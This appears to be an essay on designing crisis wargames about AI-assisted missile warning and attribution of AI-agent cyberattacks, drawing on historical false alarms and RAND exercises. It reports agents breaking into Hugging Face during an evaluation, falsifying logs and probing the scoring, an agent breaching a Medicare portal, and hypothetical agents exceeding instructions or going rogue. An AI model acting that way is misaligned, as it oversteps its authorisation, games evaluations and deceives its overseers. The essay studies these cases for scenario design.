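| Missed event | Six launchers left the base under cloud | "No change since yesterday" | The last clear image is eleven hours old |
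| Deception | State B has set out inflatable launchers | "Twelve additional launchers" | They give off no engine heat |
| Outdated data | The launchers left the forest last night | A map with launchers in the forest | The time stamp of the map layer |
| Confident but wrong summary | An analyst wrote "possibly an exercise" | "State B is preparing to strike" | The analyst's own report |
| Several reports from one source | One blurred image lies behind every report | "Three sources confirm" | The same image number in all three |

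### Two false warnings

The false warning of 9 November 1979 entered the warning system after the sensors. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that runs missile warning, was testing new software. The U.S. Space Force describes a planned simulation of a third world war on an off-line backup system, with hundreds of artificial launch messages. The simulated attack reached the live displays, which showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* recounts that it appeared at four command centres at once and looked like an all-out attack on command posts, bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. The satellites did not confirm an attack, and officials decided after six minutes that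 there was none, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, though other accounts say eight.

Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the false attack came from test software and moved into the live display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The organisers of a game have to decide whether a technician made a mistake, because otherwise they cannot answer a player who telephones the technician.

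On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then of four more. The usual explanation is that the satellite's sensors picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that he had never been certain, but had reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the system, which was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Much of what the public knows about that night comes from Petrov's interviews, so his reasoning may have become tidier as he retold the story.

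These two alarms call for different clues in a game. In 1983, Petrov could doubt the warning because a first strike with only five missiles made no sense. The 1979 warning looked plausible because it was written to resemble an attack, so only the sensors could show that it was false. A designer who wants to know whether players think about the enemy's plans can use an implausible attack like the one in 1983. Testing whether they check the sensors requires a plausible attack.

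Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200, and a third reported that other warning systems had detected nothing. The calls are often placed in 1979. The National Security Archive dated them to 9 November of that year when it published its collection, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, places them on 3 June 1980. Whatever the date, the three calls make a good sequence of injects, with the contradicting evidence arriving last.

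### What an alert is worth

How much State A's leaders should trust an alert depends on the system's accuracy and on how likely strike preparations were before the alert came. Suppose the system detects 95 per cent of real strike preparations and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of other cases. Suppose also that in peacetime State B is preparing a strike in 1 case out of 1,000. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 involve real preparations, and the system flags 95 of them. It also flags 2 per cent of the other 99,900, or 1,998. Only 95 of the 2,093 alerts are real, or about 4.5 per cent.

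Bayes' rule does the same calculation for any figures. Write q for the probability of strike preparations before the alert (the prior), d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate. After an alert, the probability is:

P(preparations | alert) = dq / (dq + f(1 − q))

| Situation | Prior q | Detection d | False alarms f | After the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 0.1% | 95% | 2% | 4.5% |
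| Crisis | 10% | 95% | 2% | 84% |
| Crisis with unusual activity | 10% | 95% | 20% | 35% |
| Peacetime, second independent alert | 4.5% | 95% | 2% | 69% |

In the second row the software is the same as in peacetime and only the politics has changed. Real officials seem to have weighed alarms against the politics in roughly this way. According to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), they told reporters they had been sceptical of the November 1979 alarm. The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks the same alarm during serious tension might have led them to launch bombers or worse, according to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument.

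The third row matters most to a designer. State A's engineers measured the 2 per cent false-alarm rate in peacetime. In a crisis, State B moves its launchers out of their garages, cancels leave and changes its radio codes. It might do all of this merely to protect itself, but the classifier may label much of it as strike preparations. If the false-alarm rate rises to 20 per cent, the probability that State B is preparing to strike, given an alert, is 35 per cent instead of 84. Under the waiting rule, which has a threshold of 0.6, State A would strike at 84 per cent and wait at 35. The decision switches from striking to waiting at a false-alarm rate of about 7 per cent. Nobody in State A can know whether the actual rate is above or below that, because the system has never run in a crisis like this one.

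The comparison with 0.6 also assumes that preparations always end in an attack. If State B calls off half of them, the probability of an attack falls from 84 to 42 per cent, and State A should wait after all. Players can easily overlook the difference between preparations and an attack if the screen shows "strike preparations: 84%" in red.

The absence of an alert during the crisis is also evidence, and it lowers the probability of strike preparations from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. That reassurance is false if the launchers are among the 5 per cent that the system misses.

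Hart and Goldwater published some of the few available figures on false alarms. In 1979 the American command posts held 78 conferences to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, and they held another 69 in the first half of 1980. None of the 147 turned out to be an attack. Such a record makes scepticism reasonable, but it also makes people careless. Marshall Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, wrote after the 1979 alarm that he found the complacency about false alerts disturbing. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the staff could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first. A good game could test this by giving players two false alarms and then a true one.

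### When reports repeat one another

In peacetime, a second alert raises the probability that State B is preparing a strike from 4.5 per cent to about 69 per cent, but only if the second system errs independently of the first. If it repeats the first system's output, it adds no information and the probability stays at 4.5 per cent. Most real systems fall between these two cases. Suppose that whenever the first system raises a false alarm, the second also does so half the time, perhaps because both were trained on the same images. The second alert then raises the probability only to about 8 per cent.

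The United States requires two warning systems to agree, and they detect different things. Satellites register the heat of a rocket engine, and radars track the missile itself. A cloud that reflects sunlight may trigger a false alarm from the satellites but is unlikely to trigger one from the radars.

The false alarms of June 1980 show how one source can look like several. Early on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, more. Bomber crews started their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's command centre also received indications of an attack. All these indications had come from NORAD, whose own screens showed no missiles. NORAD had no display of the data it was sending out. A faulty chip had been replacing zeros with twos in the missile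 count of a routine message.

Officers at the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. Modern software could easily remove the last clue by reconciling conflicting figures before anyone sees them, which shows every command post the same false attack. In a game, half the groups could see the raw, contradictory numbers and the other half a single reconciled figure.

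The reaction also continued after the alarm was found to be false. The Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference to close the matter, but standing procedure required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off when that conference was called. It took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no threat. Umpires can therefore let some of the players' earlier orders continue after an alarm proves false.

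Engineers then changed the software to recognise the fault if it returned. The fault returned on 6 June, but the changed software did not immediately recognise it, as the secretary of defense told President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). When players order a repair during a game, the umpire should not assume that it works.

### How people treat a machine's advice

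The last step is the person who reads the machine's output. Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong output (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's output even though it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Both tendencies have contributed to deaths. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people after the automated identification failed and the crews followed a practice of relying on it. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

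*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on the subject in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. An adviser then recommended an answer, and respondents could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its advice was right. In some rounds, respondents received no advice.

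When the adviser was an AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answers 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. But the measure counts every change, including those from wrong to right, so it shows how much people relied on the AI and only indirectly whether they relied on it too much. Background in AI also explained very little of the variation in the answers.

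Kahn and her colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covered the easier rounds in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer.

| AI contradicts the first answer, easier rounds | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
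| Followed wrong advice, share of all such trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right advice, share of all such trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of wrong-advice trials (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first two rows understate both errors because their denominator includes all contradictions, whether the AI was right or wrong. The last row counts only wrong advice. These figures imply that roughly half of the contradictions were correct, which would mean that both groups refused more than four out of five corrections they should have accepted.

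This stubbornness may have little to do with machines. The cadets changed their answers about equally often for an AI (6.5 per cent) and for a human analyst (6.1 per cent). Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from people's confidence in their own first answers. The public had little reason for such confidence, since they identified only 52 per cent of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, about the same as guessing. The cadets identified 77 per cent, which gave them another reason to resist wrong advice, but they still did better than the public after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The researchers suspect that military training made the difference but cannot show it, and the two surveys were three years apart.

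The cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of trials when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still being tested. The difference was negligible among the public. In a game with officers, one sentence about testing in the opening briefing could therefore affect the result more than whether a machine or a person gives the advice.

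Wehsener and colleagues also observed distrust in a crisis game, where players had more confidence in human sources than in machine ones. Some pointed out that officials have learnt how far to doubt human intelligence but not how far to doubt an algorithm's output. Others warned that people overestimate human intelligence. The researchers did not measure the gap in confidence, and many of the players were AI specialists, who may be harder to convince than the average minister.

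These experiments leave two gaps that a designer can fill. Kahn's respondents never had to notice that an alarm was missing, so errors of omission remain untested. A scenario in which the screen shows no alert but a traveller seems worried would test them. The aircraft experiments also never stated how reliable the adviser was, so nobody could calculate how much to trust it. In the running example, the organisers choose the 95 and 2 per cent rates themselves. If they tell the players these rates and the 10 per cent prior, the correct estimate of the probability that the alert is true is 84 per cent, and the organisers can measure how far above or below it each group's estimate falls.

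### Writing the inject

An inject of this kind begins with facts hidden from the players. In an invented example, State B moves eight launchers out of Base 3 at 04:10 because its leaders fear an attack. The crews have no orders to fire, and they bring field kitchens because they expect to stay in the forest for a week. State A's classifier was trained on pictures of exercises in which launchers left the base only to practise firing, so it labels the convoy "strike preparations". The radio report that seems to confirm this label comes from an analyst who had already seen it.

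The screen shows much less:

> 04:22. Strike preparations at Base 3. Confidence: high. Two sources.

The organisers' notes should define "Confidence: high" and any number shown to the players, even if the players never learn the definitions. "95 per cent" could be the share of real preparations that the system detects, the score that the classifier gave this image, or the probability that State B is preparing a strike. In the running example, the first is 95 per cent, while the last may be 84, 35 or 4.5 per cent. Players' confusion of these figures is worth recording, but the organisers can identify it only if they know which figure they displayed. Wehsener and colleagues noticed a similar confusion over the word "explainability", which the technical players took to mean methods built into a model and the policymakers took to mean an expert who could tell them how the model had reached its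 conclusion.

For the likely questions, the organisers prepare these answers:

| If the players ask for | They receive |
|---|---|
| The time of the image | 04:12 |
| The two sources | One image; one radio analyst, who had seen the image |
| Other explanations | "Not assessed" |
| The image itself | A convoy of eight launchers and three field kitchens |
| The false-alarm rate | "2 per cent in peacetime testing" |

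If the machine mistakes other activity for preparations to launch a missile, field kitchens at the site can reveal the error, because a launch crew would not need a week's food. The scenario should include at least one such clue that a competent staff could find by asking questions. Otherwise, the results will only show which players guessed well. The clue should not appear on the first screen, because then the game would only test whether players had read it.

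Some groups should see the same screen with a different ground truth, in which State B is preparing to strike and the convoy has no kitchens. If every alarm is false, a group that distrusts all machines will appear wise. The experiments with aircraft suggest that such groups will be common.

The system's earlier reports also affect how players respond to the alert. A 2016 review that Kahn and her colleagues cite found that people made more automation bias errors with a system that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Four correct reports in the first hour will therefore make the fifth more persuasive. All groups need the same history of reports, unless the organisers want to test the effect of that history.

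The organisers can measure how the alert changed players' judgement by borrowing the method of the aircraft experiments. Each player writes down the probability that State B is about to attack, both before and after seeing the alert. Some groups can receive the same report from a human analyst instead, so that the organisers don't mistake a general reluctance to revise estimates for distrust of AI.

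### When the rival's machine is wrong

State B also has warning software, which may misread what State A does to protect itself. Suppose that State A's players respond to the alert by sending bomber crews to their aircraft and starting the engines. Hart and Goldwater defended this step in June 1980 as a prudent way to save the bombers from an attack, and it did not authorise anyone to fly to a target. But State B's satellites detect only that the engines are running. Its classifier labels this "strike preparations", and State B sends more launchers into the forest.

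State A's system now raises a second alert because State B has moved its launchers in response to State A's bombers. State B would have done this whether it was planning an attack or was merely frightened, so the alert is almost no evidence of its plans. The players may still treat it as confirmation and raise their estimate of the probability that State B is planning an attack from 4.5 per cent towards 69. This mistake can happen even if every component works correctly, and a better sensor would not prevent it.

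In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether an American false alarm could set off such a chain reaction through the Soviet warning system. An official would not rule it out and hoped that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had already written to Carter to complain about the alarm of November 1979, which he called "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that nobody had informed America's leaders. Washington replied that parts of his message were "inaccurate and unacceptable". According to the National Security Archive, it is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had detected the alert itself or learnt of it from the newspapers. The exchange makes a good later inject, in which the alarm is over and the players have to answer an angry letter from the rival.

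Military exercises can also cause misperception. During Able Archer, a NATO command exercise in 1983, Soviet forces took unusual readiness measures. According to Eurasia Review, a later American intelligence review concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared a real attack, but did not establish how strong that fear was.

To include the reverse case, the organisers take their list of how the adversary interprets each likely move and add what State B's system will display for each one. In a two-sided game, State B's players see that display and draw their own conclusions. Surveillance flights belong on the list because players in CSIS's games worried that a rival would misread such flights.

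State A's players may try to prevent the misreading by phoning to explain that the bombers are only taking cover. The organisers should decide beforehand where that information goes. State B's president may believe the explanation while the classifier, which works from images alone, keeps flagging strike preparations every ten minutes.

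## Building uncertain attribution into the scenario

State A can tell that a launcher on a satellite image belongs to State B, even if it can't tell what the crew intends, but a computer failure doesn't show who caused it. In the next stage of the running example, which still uses invented states and figures, the cranes, gates and customs computers at State A's six largest ports stop at 09:00, two days after the convoy left Base 3. Within an hour, State A's cabinet learns that the ports' network was breached. The cabinet suspects State B and has until 18:00 to decide whether to shut down State B's ports in return.

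The question "Who did this?" contains four separate questions: which system acted, who operated it, whether anyone intended the act, and who is responsible for it. Evidence that answers one can leave the others open.

### Four questions inside one

Investigators who identify a missile can usually also infer who launched it and that the launch was deliberate, because few states own a given type and normally somebody has to order the launch. With an AI agent, intent can remain unknown even after investigators identify the system and its operator. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that works through a task in many steps without asking a person to approve each one. Suppose a security contractor in State B told an agent to map the networks of State A's ports and change nothing, but the agent exceeded its instructions and shut the ports down. Investigators may identify the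 agent from its traces, and the contractor may even admit to running it. State A still doesn't know whether anyone wanted the ports to close, because somebody may have added a spoken instruction to the written one.

There are also many possibilities between an order and an accident. The contractor may have run the agent despite having seen it exceed its instructions before. An official may have set a goal so loose ("put pressure on their trade") that closing the ports was one way to meet it. The designer has to choose one of these as the ground truth, because State A's players will ask State B whether it knew this could happen.

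| | State B ordered it | Criminals | Agent without an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which system acted | An AI agent | An AI agent | An AI agent |
| Who operated it | State B's cyber command | A gang abroad | A contractor in State B |
| Whether anyone intended the outage | Yes, State B's president | Yes, for ransom | No |
| Who answers for it | State B | The gang, perhaps also its host country | In dispute |

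The top row is the same in every column, so the cabinet still won't know whom to blame if an investigator proves only that an AI agent closed the ports.

Organisers can write down as ground truth which system acted, who ran it and what that person wanted. They can't do this for the bottom row, who answers for the outage, because the two governments argue about that. State A may hold State B responsible even if it is convinced that nobody in State B's government knew. For that row, organisers can fix in advance only what the states have agreed on, such as a treaty that makes a government liable for agents run from its territory.

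Players should therefore answer the four questions separately. If two ministers both write "State B, 80 per cent", one may mean that the software came from State B and the other that State B's president ordered an attack. Their matching answers would then hide the fact that they are considering very different responses, such as a lawsuit and a war.

### Three clues and a deadline

At 09:00 State A's intelligence chief gives the cabinet starting probabilities of 0.5 that State B ordered the outage, 0.3 that criminals caused it and 0.2 that an AI agent acted without an order. Three clues then arrive. For each one, the organisers write down how likely it would be under each explanation.

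At 10:00 an aide points out that State B's defence minister threatened State A's shipping the evening before. State B's ministers have made such threats on about three days in ten during the crisis, so the probability of one the day before an unrelated outage is 0.3. The organisers estimate that the probability would be higher, at 0.6, if State B's government had ordered the outage.

At 15:00 investigators find traces of an AI agent in the ports' network. If State B ordered the attack, the probability of finding such traces is 0.3, because State B might use an agent but also has human teams. If a gang attacked, the probability is 0.1, because gangs in this invented world mostly use cheaper tools. If an agent acted without an order, the probability is 0.8, because investigators would probably find its traces unless it had erased them.

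At 21:00 the full list of damage comes in, and it includes the terminals that load grain for State B. The probability of the terminals being hit is 0.3 if State B was responsible, since its planners would normally spare their own country's food supply. It is 0.5 if criminals were responsible, since they wouldn't care either way, and 0.7 if the cause was an agent spreading through every connected system, since it would probably reach the terminals too.

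Bayes' rule works for three explanations as it did for a single alert. Multiplying each explanation's prior probability by the likelihood of the minister's threat under that explanation gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. These add up to 0.45, so the threat raises the probability of the first explanation from 50 per cent to 0.30 / 0.45, or 67 per cent.

| Time | Clue | Likelihoods (order, criminals, agent) | State B ordered it | Criminals | Agent without an order |
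|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | None | – | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 10:00 | The threat | 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| 15:00 | The agent's traces | 0.3, 0.1, 0.8 | 61% | 6% | 33% |
| 21:00 | The grain terminals | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 41% | 7% | 52% |

The traces establish which system acted, but they lower the probability that State B ordered the action by only six percentage points. They mainly rule out the criminals. Players who hear "it was an AI" may well rule out State B instead, and a designer can check their written estimates for that mistake.

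Suppose that a justified retaliation would help State A as much as a mistaken one would harm it. State A should then retaliate when the probability of an order is above 50 per cent. At the 18:00 deadline the probability is 61 per cent, so State A disables State B's ports. Three hours later it is 41 per cent, and the same rule would have led the cabinet not to retaliate. If the organisers judge the decision by the ground truth alone, they will record an error even though the players did what the evidence supported at the time. The right figure to compare the players' estimates with is therefore 61 per cent.

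Together, the clues give a probability of 41 per cent whatever order they arrive in, but the order determines what the cabinet believes at 18:00. If the clue about the grain terminals has not arrived by then, the probability is 61 per cent. It is 51 per cent without the agent's traces and 26 per cent without the threat. A designer can therefore come close to deciding whether State A retaliates just by scheduling the messages. An analytic game could use this by withholding a different clue from each set of groups and recording who asks what is still missing.

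The calculation assumes that, within each explanation, one clue doesn't make another more likely. That is doubtful for the traces and the grain terminals, since an agent that spreads widely probably also leaves more traces. The calculation also assumes that State B isn't staging an accident. If State B wanted to blame a runaway agent, it would make sure that State A's investigators found traces of one. If the likelihood of finding the traces given an order is 0.8 rather than 0.3, the discovery raises the probability of an order from 67 to 81 per cent instead of lowering it to 61. Two ministers can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same forensic report and both be consistent. The note-taker should record which of them thinks State B would stage an accident.

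### Clues that hold up at the debrief

A clue is fair if the ground truth could easily have produced it and a competent player can see why it matters. Multiplying the likelihoods gives a rough check. If an agent acted without an order, the probability of all three clues appearing is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 17 per cent. It is about 5 per cent if State B ordered the action and 1.5 per cent if the criminals were responsible. If a designer makes the criminals guilty and keeps these clues, players will see evidence that such a crime would produce in only about one case in 67, and they will have good reason to object when they learn the ground truth.

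An ambiguous clue shifts the probabilities without eliminating any suspect. No likelihood should be 0 or 1, and even a very low one can nearly rule a suspect out. The criminals are almost ruled out by 15:00 because of a single likelihood of 0.1. If gangs in the scenario used agents as often as State B does (0.3), the probability that the criminals were responsible would still be 16 per cent after the traces. Designers take a risk if they estimate these likelihoods alone, because they know the answer. They can show each clue to a few colleagues who don't, ask how many of ten outages ordered by State B would look like this, and take the median, as umpires do when they estimate the odds that a move will succeed.

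Each clue also needs a cause that the organisers can explain afterwards. "We wanted to confuse you" is not one. If the organisers write a cause for every clue under each ground truth, they can run the same clues with more than one truth:

| Clue | If an agent acted without an order | If State B ordered the outage |
|---|---|---|
| The threat | The minister knew nothing; he says such things twice a week | The minister knew the date |
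| The agent's traces | The agent never tidied up after itself | State B chose an agent so that it could deny the attack |
| The grain terminals | The agent followed every connection | The planners didn't know that the terminals shared a network |

This matters if the organisers want to grade the players' probabilities against what happened. If 100 groups see all three clues, State B should have ordered the outage in about 41 of the games, criminals should have caused it in 7, and an AI agent acting without orders should have caused it in 52. If the agent caused the outage in every game, the highest grades would go to players who guessed it was responsible because the game is about AI.

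### RAND's exercises

RAND has run an exercise on almost exactly this problem, using a scenario called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of it, held over two months from the spring of 2025. The format comes from RAND's "Day After" exercises, in which participants advise on a crisis in successive turns. RAND first developed these exercises to study nuclear proliferation. *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how RAND then adapted the method to cyber conflict, running a crisis between Iran and the United States six times between January and June 1995.

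In each run of the 2025 version, eleven to fourteen people played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the group of cabinet-level officials who advise the president. A facilitator played the national security advisor. A run took two hours, and participants needed no preparation. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix ranged from one official among twelve people in the third run to all eleven in the fourth.

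The scenario begins with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems across the United States, which kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. The committee has to recommend a response before anyone knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, it learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents, whose goals are unknown, have spread through networks around the world and begun to take over factories.

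What participants recommended in the first turn depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspect | Response the participants favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Indispensable partner |

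The participants regarded these responses as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly ask China for close help with a rogue agent while mobilising against it in the Taiwan Strait. Wrongly blaming China would therefore waste effort and also make an enemy of the government whose help the United States needed.

They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever the attacker was, which Smith and colleagues call no-regret responses. They named strengthening cyber defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Any scenario about attribution should offer such moves. In the port example, State A could disconnect its undamaged ports and switch to paper customs forms while it investigates. If players can only retaliate or do nothing,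 the game will exaggerate the importance of identifying the attacker.

Not knowing whether more attacks were coming swayed participants towards more aggressive responses and preventive action, even when that action was itself disruptive. They also worried that China or another state would exploit the confusion, and asked for ways to deter this. For crisis stability, the shift towards action may be the most troubling observation in the report. In the waiting rule from the first section, uncertainty matters only through the estimate p, but in these runs uncertainty itself seems to have pushed people towards acting.

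They wanted tools for tracing an AI agent to its origin or owner, and separate tools for telling an accident from an intentional attack. The port example has the same split, because the contractor's confession would establish who ran the agent but not whether the incident was an accident. The gap is different in Robot Insurgency, where the committee knows by the second turn what kind of system attacked and that it is out of control, but has no operator to call and nobody to hold responsible.

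These games are exploratory, and their results are lists of what came up in discussion. RAND's analysts drew the key issues from notes, and the report doesn't record how many participants favoured each response or how probable they thought each suspect was. The team also made small changes to the scenario between runs. For studying attribution, the bigger limitation is that the second turn gives the committee the correct attribution. The exercise shows how people act before and after they know the source of the attack, but not whether they would have identified it themselves or how they would respond to a confident but wrong attribution. Smith and colleagues propose giving some future groups the ability to analyse and attribute the attack quickly, which would come closer to an experiment. Future organisers should also leave the words "Robot Insurgency" out of the players' papers.

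*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on RAND exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials know from the start which model is involved and that its developer didn't intend the attacks. They have to decide who is accountable for them, which is awkward because their own government has publicly backed and funded the developer. Acting against the company would mean admitting a failure of governance and damaging a strategic asset.

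The officials had no independent way to assess the model, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them. The same dependence is a useful complication for the port example, where the contractor in State B is both the best witness and the chief suspect. The officials also had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, and according to Shamir and colleagues they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. In the second turn, a competitor published a model that anyone could download, with equal capabilities and few safeguards. The government then lost its leverage over the first developer. It would presumably also have more trouble learning who was running the model, since a developer has no customer records for software that people run on their own machines.

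### How long the answers take

Designers can estimate how slowly such answers arrive from two well-publicised incidents that AI agents caused in 2026, both mentioned in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's own account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), while those for Australia are the reported dates.

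| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | The Australian government is unaware |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Nobody has traced them to OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public knows of an attack but not who ran the agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were the likely attackers | OpenAI knows the system and the operator |
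| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | The public can read what the agents were probably after |
| 10 September | The Australian government learns of the June breach | 84 days have passed |

It took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to find the operator, and more than six weeks for anyone to publish a considered view of the agents' purpose. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents had attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. That conclusion concerns the agents' aims and leaves open whether any person intended the attack and whether OpenAI should have foreseen it.

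By this measure, Robot Insurgency is realistic about the operator but optimistic about everything else. Its committee gets a confirmed attribution after one week, about as long as OpenAI needed. But OpenAI had good reasons to search its own records, while State B's contractor has strong reasons to withhold the same kind of records. Falsified logs would slow the investigation further, and in the port example they would also make the traces found at 15:00 weaker evidence.

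The Australian case shows a different delay. The dates don't show when OpenAI noticed the breach, so it may have gone unnoticed for most of the 84 days, or OpenAI may have noticed it early and taken most of that time to report it. The result was the same for the government, but the difference matters a great deal in a scenario. If State B's contractor hasn't noticed what its agent did, State B's denial is sincere. If the contractor noticed on the first evening and told nobody, the denial is false, although the president who issues it believes it.

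Two peacetime incidents, both involving one company's agents, are weak evidence for a general rule, but they suggest that no honest investigation will finish within a one-day crisis. A designer who wants the players to learn the truth during play can jump forward between moves, for example from the day of the outage to day 9, when State A identifies the contractor, and then to day 46, when it learns what the agent was doing. The players then have to deal with the consequences of their first-day orders. If the crisis lasts only a day, the designer should leave the answer for the debrief or give State B a reason to confess.

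### A message to the other capital

Participants in all four runs of Robot Insurgency wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI, set up before any crisis. The US and Chinese governments have now announced something similar. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements they issued after Presidents Trump and Xi met in September. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version uses "AI incidents" instead.

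The US-China channel for AI incidents was still unfinished in November. In a speech reported by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries "are establishing" it. The September announcement gave no starting date and left open which incidents count and what information each side will share, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments scheduled their next round of talks for 27 November, after a first round led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, according to *中美人工智慧對話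 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

A game set in late 2026 should therefore give its players an agreement and a telephone number that may not reach anyone useful, rather than a working hotline, and let them argue about whether to call. Bessent and He also run the trade talks, so a player might reasonably wonder whether a warning about a cyberattack would go to someone who negotiates tariffs. The two governments separately agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Choosing between a civilian line and a military one is also a signal, because a call from a general suggests that State A already thinks it is under attack.

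For a game set later, the designer has to decide what would trigger a call, because the governments have not specified it and experts disagree. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would have produced a call when the agent first entered the port network, before anything broke, while Chan's would have produced one only after the cranes stopped. Triolo also points out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report incidents, and the 84 days in Australia show how much depends on that.

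Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks. This division is sensible for planning but hard to apply during a crisis, because State A will probably learn last whether anyone intended the act. If the channel is only for accidents, State A has to decide whether the incident was an accident before it can use the channel to ask what happened.

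The value of a message through the channel depends on what it contains. Suppose that at 16:00, when State A puts the probability of an order at 61 per cent, State B writes, "A contractor's agent did this. Nobody ordered it." Assume State B would be 60 per cent likely to send this message if it were true, 40 per cent likely if it had ordered the attack, and certain not to send it if criminals were responsible. The probability of an order falls only to 56 per cent, and State A still retaliates at 18:00. Now suppose the message includes the agent's complete records. State B would still be 60 per cent likely to send it if it were true, but would have only a 10 per cent chance of forging the records in time. The probability of an order then falls from 61 to 24 per cent, and State A holds back.

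That suggests three versions of the scenario: no channel, a channel for words and a channel for records. State B would give away the most in the third, since the records would show State A what else the contractor had been mapping. Participants in one run of Robot Insurgency raised the possibility that a rogue agent had compromised the telecommunications network. State A's players might then doubt whether the message came from State B.

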